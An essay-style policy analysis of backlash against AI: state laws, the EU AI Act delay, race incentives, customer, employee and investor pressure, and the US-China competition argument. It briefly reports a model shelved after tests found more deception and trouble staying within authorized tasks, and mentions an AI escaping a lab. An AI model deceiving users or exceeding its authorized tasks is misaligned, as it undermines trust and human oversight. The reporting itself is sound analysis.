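Neither law requires a lab to pass a test before it releases a model. Both legislatures had earlier passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after lawmakers accepted changes that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

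Public anger about data centers contributed little to these laws. Legislators and safety groups wrote them before that anger peaked, and companies weakened them in negotiations that few voters followed. Olson's theory predicts this for rules whose benefits are spread thinly across the public.

### Washington's other levers

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 that would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress enacts safeguards on safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. It would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire when the current session ends in early January. Its sponsors can introduce it again, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Many Democrats who ran against data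 centers this year wanted companies to cover their own costs, a much smaller demand than a national halt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These demands are part of an investigation and don't establish that anyone broke the law.

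The FTC can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, so it could check whether labs keep the promises in the plans that SB 53 requires them to publish. But it has no clear power to stop a lab that is open about taking large risks.

### Europe's retreat

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is much broader. It bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets separate rules for the most capable models. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and in 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to delay most of those rules until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. They also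 extended some of the law's lighter treatment of small firms to mid-sized ones.

Competitiveness was the main political argument. In an influential 2024 report to the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had warned that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. The practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

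European opponents of GM crops targeted supermarkets and fields. The companies that had to comply with the high-risk AI rules knew the exact deadline, but few Europeans could name a rule or its deadline, so politicians risked very little by postponing one.

But the delay did not apply to the rules that matter most for the race. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models sold in the EU have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, Europe has eased its rules for businesses that use AI more than its rules for the labs that develop frontier models.

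### What a rule does to a race

A rule can make caution cheaper for a company by requiring its rivals to be cautious too. In a hypothetical example, two labs each decide whether to spend a month testing a model before release. Testing costs $10 million. Skipping it brings an expected loss of $30 million from accidents and lawsuits, but if only one lab skips testing, it takes $60 million of business from the other.

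| One lab's result, in millions of dollars | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | −10 | −70 |
| It skips | +30 | −30 |

Each lab does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, so both skip and lose $30 million each. If each lab expects skipping to cost it more than $40 million in fines, both test. Neither then pays a fine, and each is $20 million better off than when both skipped. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a law that requires something it won't do alone.

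If the same fine applies to only one lab, that lab tests and ends up at −70, while its rival skips testing, takes the first lab's customers and gains 30.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have broad coverage because they apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and a large lab can hardly give up its customers in California and New York. A state with a big enough market can impose conditions on companies based elsewhere, much as the American ban on supersonic flight applied to the British-French Concorde. The main gaps are labs below the revenue threshold and foreign labs that only post their weights online, which have few assets in either state for a court to seize.

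Their penalties are much too small to make the lab in the example run the tests. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that meets the threshold. Even if the lab were certain to be fined, it would still gain $39 million by skipping the tests, and a lab could avoid the fine by writing a weak safety plan and following it. The EU's maximum fine would be large enough. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, it is $300 million, so a one-in-seven chance of paying it would outweigh the gain from skipping the tests.

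The state laws do more for openness. If only one lab reported its accidents, it would look more dangerous than rivals that kept quiet, and requiring everyone to report removes that disadvantage. The laws do less to reduce the secrecy that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because SB 53's summaries on internal models go to the state, not to competitors.

A data center moratorium does badly on both counts. Its effect on a company depends on how much that company has already built. Suppose one lab has 8 gigawatts and plans to add 2, while another has 3 and plans to add 5. The first lab would lead by 10 to 8 without a moratorium, but by 8 to 3 if a moratorium stopped all the additions. The second lab might then cut its testing to catch up. A halt in one state also favors companies that planned to build in another.

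The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would remove the differences between states but keep the advantage of whoever had built first. It would limit how fast American labs as a group could grow, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act attempts. But a lab that tested its models for a year would get no more electricity than one that didn't test them, so a moratorium gives neither a reason to be careful. Lawmakers could change that by letting companies build only if they meet safety standards, and the bill's requirement for safeguards before construction resumes is a step in that direction.

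## Pressure on companies from customers, employees and investors

Customers, employees, investors, insurers and people who sue can pressure a lab without a new law. Whether they make the lab more careful depends largely on how much of its activity they can see.

### When caution pays

In the earlier example of two labs, each did better by skipping a month of testing, whatever its rival did. Now suppose some customers care about safety and would move $50 million of business to whichever lab seems more careful. A lab could then skip the tests and spend $5 million advertising itself as careful.

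The table gives one lab's result, in millions of dollars, when its rival skips testing and doesn't advertise.

| | Customers ignore safety | Customers can check | Customers believe the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests | −70 | −20 | −20 |
| It skips | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| It skips and advertises caution | −35 | −35 | +15 |

Testing is worthwhile for a company if customers can check that it was done and more than $40 million of business depends on it, but advertising is the better investment if customers can't check.

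### Customers

The clearest consumer boycott so far was about military use. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to its contract.

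The boycott seems to have won a real concession within days. But a one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence about long-term use. Users who switched to Claude only moved from one frontier lab to another, and the boycotters weren't asking either lab to develop AI more slowly.

Anthropic's limits on military use attracted some customers but drove away the Pentagon, a very large one. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

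A boycott would have to be very large to matter to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was above $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. That is growth of about 25 percent a month, so a boycott that permanently removed a fifth of its revenue would have set it back by about one month.

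Scarce compute also protects labs from boycotts, because a lab with a waiting list can replace a customer who leaves in protest. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said a compute shortage could force Anthropic to limit usage or delay new customers.

The labs may lose more business over cost than over disapproval. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after the companies invested in AI. Companies that cut back for this reason want cheaper or more useful models, and they want safer ones only if accidents add to their costs.

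Lost sales could even lead a lab to speed up. Anthropic has about $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If customers left, Anthropic would still owe those minimum payments and might release new models sooner to win customers back.

### Employees and protesters

Employees can often tell whether a lab keeps its promises, so publicity is less likely to satisfy them. They are also expensive to replace. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that Meta offered a few top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

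Employees' letters have had mixed results. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic, but OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

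Resignations attract more attention. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Senator Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). David Sacks, an investor close to Trump who wants faster AI development, said Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the researcher's claims. Anthropic went ahead with the sale two months later.

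Resigning also has a drawback for people who want more caution, because it leaves the decisions to less worried colleagues. Those who stay may have a lot to lose by speaking out. Axios reports that 600 OpenAI employees recently sold stock worth $6.6 billion, averaging $11 million each. That much money makes it easier to quit, but an employee who hasn't sold yet has a strong reason to keep quiet.

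Contracts can also keep former employees from criticizing a lab. In a post summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic says that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. If so, public criticism of OpenAI changed Anthropic's behavior and made it easier for former employees to warn the public.

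Workers elsewhere in the industry have leverage too, but they don't necessarily use it to slow AI. Samsung's unionized employees threatened to strike in 2026 for a larger share of the company's profits from AI chips. Samsung's stock rose when they reached a deal. A strike over safety could threaten the same revenue, but most American AI researchers aren't unionized.

Protests outside lab offices have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. One of their demands was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. A lab could agree to this without risking a pause alone, but the demand is hard to express in a short slogan. There is no evidence that the rally changed any lab's plans.

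In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted in an online group run by the campaign organization PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Violence gives labs a reason to spend more on guards and tell the public less, and it makes peaceful critics easier to dismiss.

### What companies tell investors

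Two AI developers have recently warned investors in writing about public opposition. One of them, SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, said in its prospectus that if people come to see AI as very disruptive, restrictions, prohibitions, or "societal concerns or unrest" could follow and harm its business. It also said that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, according to The Jerusalem Post.

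Anthropic's own filing, published in October 2026, warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company was therefore telling investors that advocating caution could itself cost it money.

These warnings are weak evidence of what the companies expect, because securities law requires them to disclose what could go wrong and shareholders may sue if they leave out something important. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The warnings do show that lawyers at both companies considered public hostility serious enough to mention.

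Morgan Stanley strategists wrote that opposition to AI was a key topic in their meetings with American investors, who worried most about jobs and electricity bills. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that some canceled projects and opposition to data centers were "sapping confidence".

### What investors did

Investors kept buying after voters backed limits on data centers across the country. On November 19, 16 days after the vote, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The $81.3 billion it raised was a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed that day at $97.17, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. At that price, the shares were worth about $14 billion more than Anthropic had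 charged for them.

Opposition is not yet making capital scarce for the leading labs. Anthropic's offer price might have been even higher without the backlash, but if opposition had cut it by 10 percent, the company would have raised about $8 billion less, roughly 1 percent of its computing commitments.

Even nervous investors might not ask for more caution. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a disaster that cost the world trillions of dollars would cost them, as shareholders, no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. They also gain from every release that beats a rival. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts brutal earnings calls if competitors pull ahead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits, which protects them if they want to slow down but doesn't oblige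 them to. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the company should also publish a statement of the risks its products pose to everyone else.

Insurers have a better reason to reward caution. If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, an insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. If testing halves the chance, the insurer can check that the lab did the tests and charge $5 million less. Insurers can offer this discount only for losses they could pay. Anthropic says in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, so labs would get no discount for preventing one.

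### Lawsuits

Lawsuits work best when a known victim can trace a specific harm to a specific product. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after families sued over teenagers' deaths. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement was less than 2 percent of what the company later raised from investors. It gave labs a reason to buy books but did not give them a reason to test their models.

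Victims of an AI catastrophe could sue only after it happened, and the lab that caused it could never pay for the damage, but states can sue earlier. In November 2026, Sanders welcomed a California lawsuit that he said accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly building AI models without safeguards.

Lawsuits over what a company knew can also penalize it for being open about risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors plaintiffs could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI. If courts treat such warnings as proof of guilt, lawyers will advise labs to stop giving them. Laws that require every large lab to publish its safety plans, as California's now does, partly remove the incentive to stay silent.

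### Do labs compete on trust?

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

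Jain gave the test results as the reason. Public anger may have made OpenAI more careful, but that is a guess. The company also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Companies have a weaker commercial reason to add safeguards that mostly protect people other than the customer, such as one that stops a user from designing a weapon.

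The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks after the planned date, and the model ranked second in the world. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. Labs evidently still compete on speed even when they also compete on trust.

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety. In 2026 it called for the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, to give society and safety research time to catch up. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely want this, but saying so requires very little sacrifice. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Max Tegmark, a safety campaigner, accuses the company of telling prospective investors that using AI to improve AI is its "competitive advantage".

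Giving up revenue to fix a model is better evidence of a lab's caution than making a speech. By that standard, OpenAI's canceled launch is stronger evidence than Amodei's promise. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted also counts, though it concerned how customers use AI, not how fast the company develops it.

Fortune (2026) argues that by associating Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. This message could win customers from rivals, but it could also put some people off AI altogether. Amodei blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

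### Buying from an industry people dislike

More than a billion people now use AI, and the number has kept growing as Americans' opinion of it has worsened. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Fortune, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

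The people who worry about AI and the people who use it are, to some extent, different people. In Anthropic's own survey, 70 percent of people who don't use AI worried about job loss, compared with a smaller majority, 54 percent, of those who use it at work every day. Anthropic suggests that the gap may exist because experience reveals AI's limits.

Olson's explanation of why large groups are weak also shows why someone can consistently use a chatbot and vote against the AI industry. If she cancels her subscription, she immediately loses a useful tool, but her decision barely affects the lab, and the data center down the road keeps running. She might happily give up AI if everyone else did. Voting for a moratorium is much easier for her than canceling, because a moratorium would bind her neighbors too.

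Many users don't choose AI, because an employer buys the software or a search engine puts an AI answer above its links. Fear can also increase use. A worker who expects AI to replace people in her profession has a good reason to learn it before her colleagues do, even if they would all prefer that nobody had to.

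## Whether backlash at home hands the lead to China

Many American politicians and executives warn that opposition to AI will slow the United States and leave China ahead. The warning needs careful testing because it is the reason they give most often for overruling the public.

### The argument and its premises

In *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Salo (2026) argues that the United States could lose the AI race by failing to build data centers and power plants, even if its engineers stay ahead of China's. She imagines an adversary in 2030 that can redirect a supply chain in hours, while the US military waits for computing power delayed by permit disputes. Salo accepts that worries about bills, water and noise are legitimate, and wants companies and officials to win people over.

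The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* makes the argument more bluntly, in its title. Gingrich 360's *Helping China Win* quotes Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, who wrote that attempts to halt the AI revolution "would cede the future" to people who carried on with it. By late June 2026 The Economist (2026) had put the backlash on its cover and warned that it was only getting started. In August Axios called opposition to data centers a more immediate danger to AI than China.

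The argument has four premises:

1. Democracies feel a backlash more than China does.
2. The backlash slows American work on the most capable models.
3. A slower United States loses its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for safety or freedom.

It needs all four. If the first is false, for example, opposition slows both countries and neither gains on the other.

Some people also claim that China is stirring up the opposition. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that industry groups had tracked many social media messages that they believed came from bots run by China and other countries. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026) says that leaders of a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing on the subject. That request doesn't show that the claim is true, and the industry groups have an obvious interest in blaming China. Even if the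 bots are real, large numbers of local residents signed petitions and sat through zoning hearings.

### What Chinese workers fear

Chinese workers worry about AI too, mostly because of their jobs. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu said pay in his field had fallen by more than half over the years.

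The fear is strongest among young people who want office jobs. Youth unemployment was 16.9 percent in March 2026, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026). ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 survey by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which about 72 percent of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That wording combines two worries, so some respondents may have been worried only about the weak job market. ChinaTalk also estimates that 72 percent of China's workforce does physical work, compared with 47 percent in the United States. Today's chatbots don't threaten most of those jobs.

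People can fear AI without opposing it. An analyst in Beijing told the Associated Press that she saw far less anti-AI sentiment in China than elsewhere, and that people who had left traditional workplaces were often eager to start businesses with AI. In Fei's view, "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it".

Policy specialists have also become more worried about jobs. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two surveys in which Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but the change matches what officials have said and done since.

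### How Beijing responds without elections

Scanlon attributes the government's concern to what political scientists call performance legitimacy. Citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards, so mass unemployment would threaten that bargain. Officials also fear strikes and protests, which can spread. Both concerns give officials a reason to respond to some grievances early, even though citizens can't vote them out.

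The best-documented case is in Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was expanding a robotaxi service in 2024. In June a taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, and the argument about drivers' livelihoods became a top trending topic on Chinese social media. According to Scanlon, the authorities then stopped approving new Baidu vehicles and halted the company's expansion into other cities for several months. Several members of the policy community told Sheehan that the episode had made officials take job losses seriously.

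Other concessions followed a similar pattern. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* recalls that a magazine article about delivery drivers' hardships caused public outrage in 2020, and state media then took up the drivers' cause. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* reports that platforms must apply new protections for more than 200 million gig workers by 2027, including minimum wages and maximum hours.

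Employees have also won disputes over automation. A decision that Beijing's labor bureau published as a model held that an employer can't dismiss someone simply because AI now does the job. Sheehan explains the reasoning as being that a company chooses to adopt AI, so it must bear the risks of that choice. A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in April 2026. Semafor reports that Beijing has warned companies not to eliminate roles because of AI, and that a vice premier was "shaken" by what the largest employers told him about AI's likely effect on their workforces.

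Chinese officials may even be more responsive than American ones on small matters. Scanlon cites field experiments in which local governments answered 36 percent of citizens' queries in China and 22 percent in the United States. But answering a query is much easier than canceling a project.

Censorship makes this hard to measure. A 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that could lead to collective action. A worker who is angry about AI may therefore be able to complain without finding out how many others would join her, and foreign researchers can't find out either. Sheehan heard that Wuhan's taxi drivers had paralyzed the robotaxis by repeatedly hailing and canceling them, but he found no record of it online. The story may have been a rumor, or censors may have removed the evidence.

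Sheehan points out that the officials who run the censorship see what makes people angry. They can make concessions before a protest starts, so a lack of visible protest may mean that people are content or afraid, or that the government has already given way. The government can also give way late and suddenly. China kept its strict COVID-19 rules for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks of street protests in November 2022, although the virus and a weak economy were also making the rules hard to sustain.

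The Party still chooses which grievances to answer. It has a strong reason to protect taxi drivers, who could block a city's streets. A Chinese citizen who thinks nobody should build superintelligence has no opposition party to vote for and no independent campaign to join.

### What the October guidelines slow down

On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its most cautious statement so far on AI and jobs. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) describes 18 tasks in six areas, including better monitoring of job losses and more support for people who must change occupations. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, report that officials are to assess the risks to jobs before approving AI projects with a large impact.

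The guidelines also call for prudence over "the scope, intensity and pace" of AI adoption in labor-intensive industries, as translated in Farquharson's *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026). Farquharson considers it new for such an authoritative body to call so clearly for slower adoption. Under the guidelines, companies should first use AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

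But much of the guidance is voluntary. The guidelines only encourage companies to warn affected workers in advance and to try out a buffer period before dismissals, as 证券时报's *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026) shows. In the same document, the government promises AI companies support from state investment funds and asks universities to expand AI courses. Farquharson says the government remains strongly in favor of spreading AI. It had earlier set targets of 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

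Companies also have strong reasons to press ahead. Farquharson finds that weak demand has squeezed their profits, which makes cutting labor costs more attractive. If enough of them cut jobs, workers spend less, demand weakens further and the pressure to cut grows. Many of the economists he surveys doubt that the state can afford to retrain or support everyone affected.

Adoption was growing rapidly before the guidelines came out. The research firm IDC found that 47.5 percent of Chinese industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent in 2024. According to official figures, just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers use AI, so the level depends on the definition. Neither figure can show whether the new guidelines will work.

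All these measures concern the use of AI, and none limits how much compute a Chinese lab may use or how capable a model it may train. In the United States the pattern is almost the reverse.

| | Using AI | Developing more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | People dislike AI but keep using it | Towns and states refuse or delay data centers, and two states regulate frontier labs |
| China | Officials froze robotaxi approvals, employees won dismissal cases, and the State Council urged prudence | Public discontent has produced no known limit |

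Slower use could eventually slow research a little, because labs would earn less and learn less from users. But the feedback loop that Luong describes extends beyond Chinese factories and offices. Developers around the world had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong.

So the first premise is roughly right about the race to build the most capable models. It is much weaker for the economic race, where the spread of AI matters more. Scanlon thinks China may be less able to spread disruptive AI than many in Washington assume.

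### Would a slower America lose its lead?

The United States led China by about six to nine months in late 2026. By the earlier rough calculation, delaying most of the data centers planned for 2028 by a year would set a frontier lab's training back by up to about seven months. In most cases the United States would still be ahead, but a lab with a six-month lead would fall behind if it lost seven months and nothing slowed its rivals.

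Estimates of the US lead over China vary. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, but a few percent on a public test can represent several months of work. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that when the US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on private questions, the model did worse than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

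More fundamentally, the third premise wrongly treats the follower's speed as fixed. Chinese labs learn from American ones. They can train on the answers of American models, read American research, and copy products once someone else has shown that customers want them. Just knowing that a method works, even without the details, saves a follower from spending scarce compute on methods that don't.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that the leader is *G* months of progress ahead and a backlash costs it *d* months. If a share *k* of that slowdown passes to the follower, the follower loses *kd* months, and the remaining lead is

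*G* − (1 − *k*)*d*.

The table uses a lead of eight months. The values of *k* are illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

| Share of the slowdown that passes to the follower | Lead left after the leader loses 7 months | Months the leader can lose before the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 8 |
| Half | 4.5 | 16 |
| Four-fifths | 6.6 | 40 |

If followers depended completely on the leader, slowing the leader would slow everyone equally, and the lead would never shrink.

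There is some evidence that Chinese labs depend on American ones. Between 2023 and early 2026, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American, so Chinese labs always had a leader to follow. The crackdown on distillation may also have hurt them, but Ahmed lists it alongside export controls and immature chips, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But Chinese labs have produced good research of their own, and Luong credits their open sharing of models with keeping them close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute. They could probably keep improving without a leader, though more slowly.

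McGuire considers the American lead vital, and in his view export controls and domestic safety rules support each other. If the United States stops China from using American chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and models, he argues, the American lead will grow and give the country room to regulate AI at home.

Cracking down on distillation, though, may not give the United States more room to slow down. Chinese labs that can't copy American models are further behind, but they also have less reason to slow down when American labs do. Suppose the lead is eight months and Chinese labs slow down half as much as American ones do. The United States can then lose 16 months before China catches up. If a successful crackdown raised the lead to 12 months but Chinese labs slowed down only a fifth as much as American ones, the United States could lose 15 months. Chip controls don't have this drawback,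 because they slow Chinese labs whatever American labs do.

Chips are also China's main constraint, according to Klaassen and McDonald. They think Beijing could build the world's largest data centers faster and more cheaply than the United States, but Washington controls access to the most advanced chips. The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026) calls the US government the gatekeeper to frontier models and most compute. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* reports that China is moving computing facilities to its western regions, where electricity is easiest to generate.

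American opposition to data centers limits the sites and power available to American companies. China already has plenty of both, but it lacks chips, and the opposition doesn't give it any. China's chip shortage should protect the American lead for a few years, though much less if Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips in large numbers while American construction was still stalled. Washington could also give up the advantage by allowing chip sales to China. Chipmakers would have more reason to lobby for permission if American companies couldn't find anywhere to install their chips.

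Some supporters of the argument think even a brief delay is too risky. The Daily Signal's *America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* (2026) argues that progress is now so fast that staying six months ahead of China could be decisive. That would be true if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader could never be caught. Losing two months could then matter a great deal, but only if the delay came just before that point, and nobody knows when or whether AI will reach it.

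### Does it matter who wins?

People who argue that backlash at home hands the lead to China usually begin with military power. McGuire writes that Americans won't accept losing their technological edge, or seeing adversaries use American AI to kill US soldiers. Others stress freedom, because China's government censors its citizens and watches them closely, and advanced AI could help it do both more thoroughly and put pressure on other countries. American governments can abuse AI too, but courts, newspapers and elections make that harder.

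There is also a safety argument for an American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leader will have time to make its systems safe only with a comfortable lead. The people who would build superintelligence in China may also worry less about losing control of it. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Chinese labs also usually publish their models' weights, which they cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

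The evidence about safety is thin, however, because it comes from students rather than the people who run labs. China's ruling party also has good reason to fear AI it can't control, given how afraid it is of losing control of the population. It has already slowed the rollout of robotaxis to avoid unrest.

Others think the winner's nationality matters little if the winner can't control what it has built. An AI that escaped from a lab in California would be as dangerous to people in Ohio as one that escaped from a lab in Beijing. Partly for this reason, Katzke and Futerman think winning the race is worse than a mutual pause.

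The two sides share more ground than their slogans suggest. McGuire himself calls unsafe AI and Chinese leadership both catastrophic. What separates them is mostly how they weigh one danger against the other. Suppose that a slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese victory by *x* and lowers the chance of an uncontrolled AI by *y*, and that losing control would be *m* times as bad as a Chinese victory. The slowdown is then worthwhile if

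*my* > *x*.

A slowdown that makes a Chinese victory 10 percentage points more likely is worthwhile only if it also reduces the risk of losing control of AI. That reduction must be more than two points if losing control would be five times as bad as a Chinese victory, and more than 10 points if the two would be equally bad.

Much depends on what kind of slowdown the public wins. A rule that makes every large lab test its models could lower the risk considerably with little delay. A halt to construction reduces the risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well. If China also slowed down, either by following the United States or under an agreement between the two governments, *x* could be close to zero.

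Supporters of the fourth premise also tend to assume, without explaining why, that a Chinese lead would result in Chinese dominance. The United States has been months ahead since 2023, and that lead has not allowed it to dominate China. A Chinese lead of the same length would presumably not allow China to dominate the United States either, unless self-improving AI made small leads far more valuable than they have been. It would still put the United States at a military and commercial disadvantage, especially if it lasted.

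### Trust as a competitive asset

Klaassen and McDonald argue, contrary to the usual view, that overruling public opposition would hurt the United States in its competition with China. They think the country that uses AI most widely gains the most, so Americans' distrust is already a handicap, and overruling them would deepen it. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

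Their remedy is to earn trust through independent tests of AI systems, searches for ways they could fail, a say for citizens in how governments and companies use AI, and substantial funding for workers who lose their jobs. They admit this will take time, but they think public resistance causes more delay. The AI Policy Institute's poll offers some support, since American voters were much less likely to want a ban on a local data center if it came with safeguards.

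Use doesn't follow trust very closely, which is the biggest difficulty for this reply. Americans have become more hostile to AI while using it more. In China, some of the enthusiasm may reflect fear. Sheehan quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who describes what looks like grassroots adoption as "closer to grassroots career panic", with media telling people to learn the latest AI tool to get a well-paid job. If workers adopt AI because they fear being left behind, a country can have wide use without much trust.

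The gap in actual use may also be smaller than the gap in trust. Klaassen and McDonald say that only 40 percent of American and European companies have built AI into their work. IDC's figure for Chinese industrial companies is 47.5 percent, although the two figures measure different things. According to an MIT report they cite, 95 percent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. Those companies had already adopted AI, so distrust probably does not fully explain the result. Klaassen and McDonald note that AI is harder to fit into office work than into a factory that is already automated.

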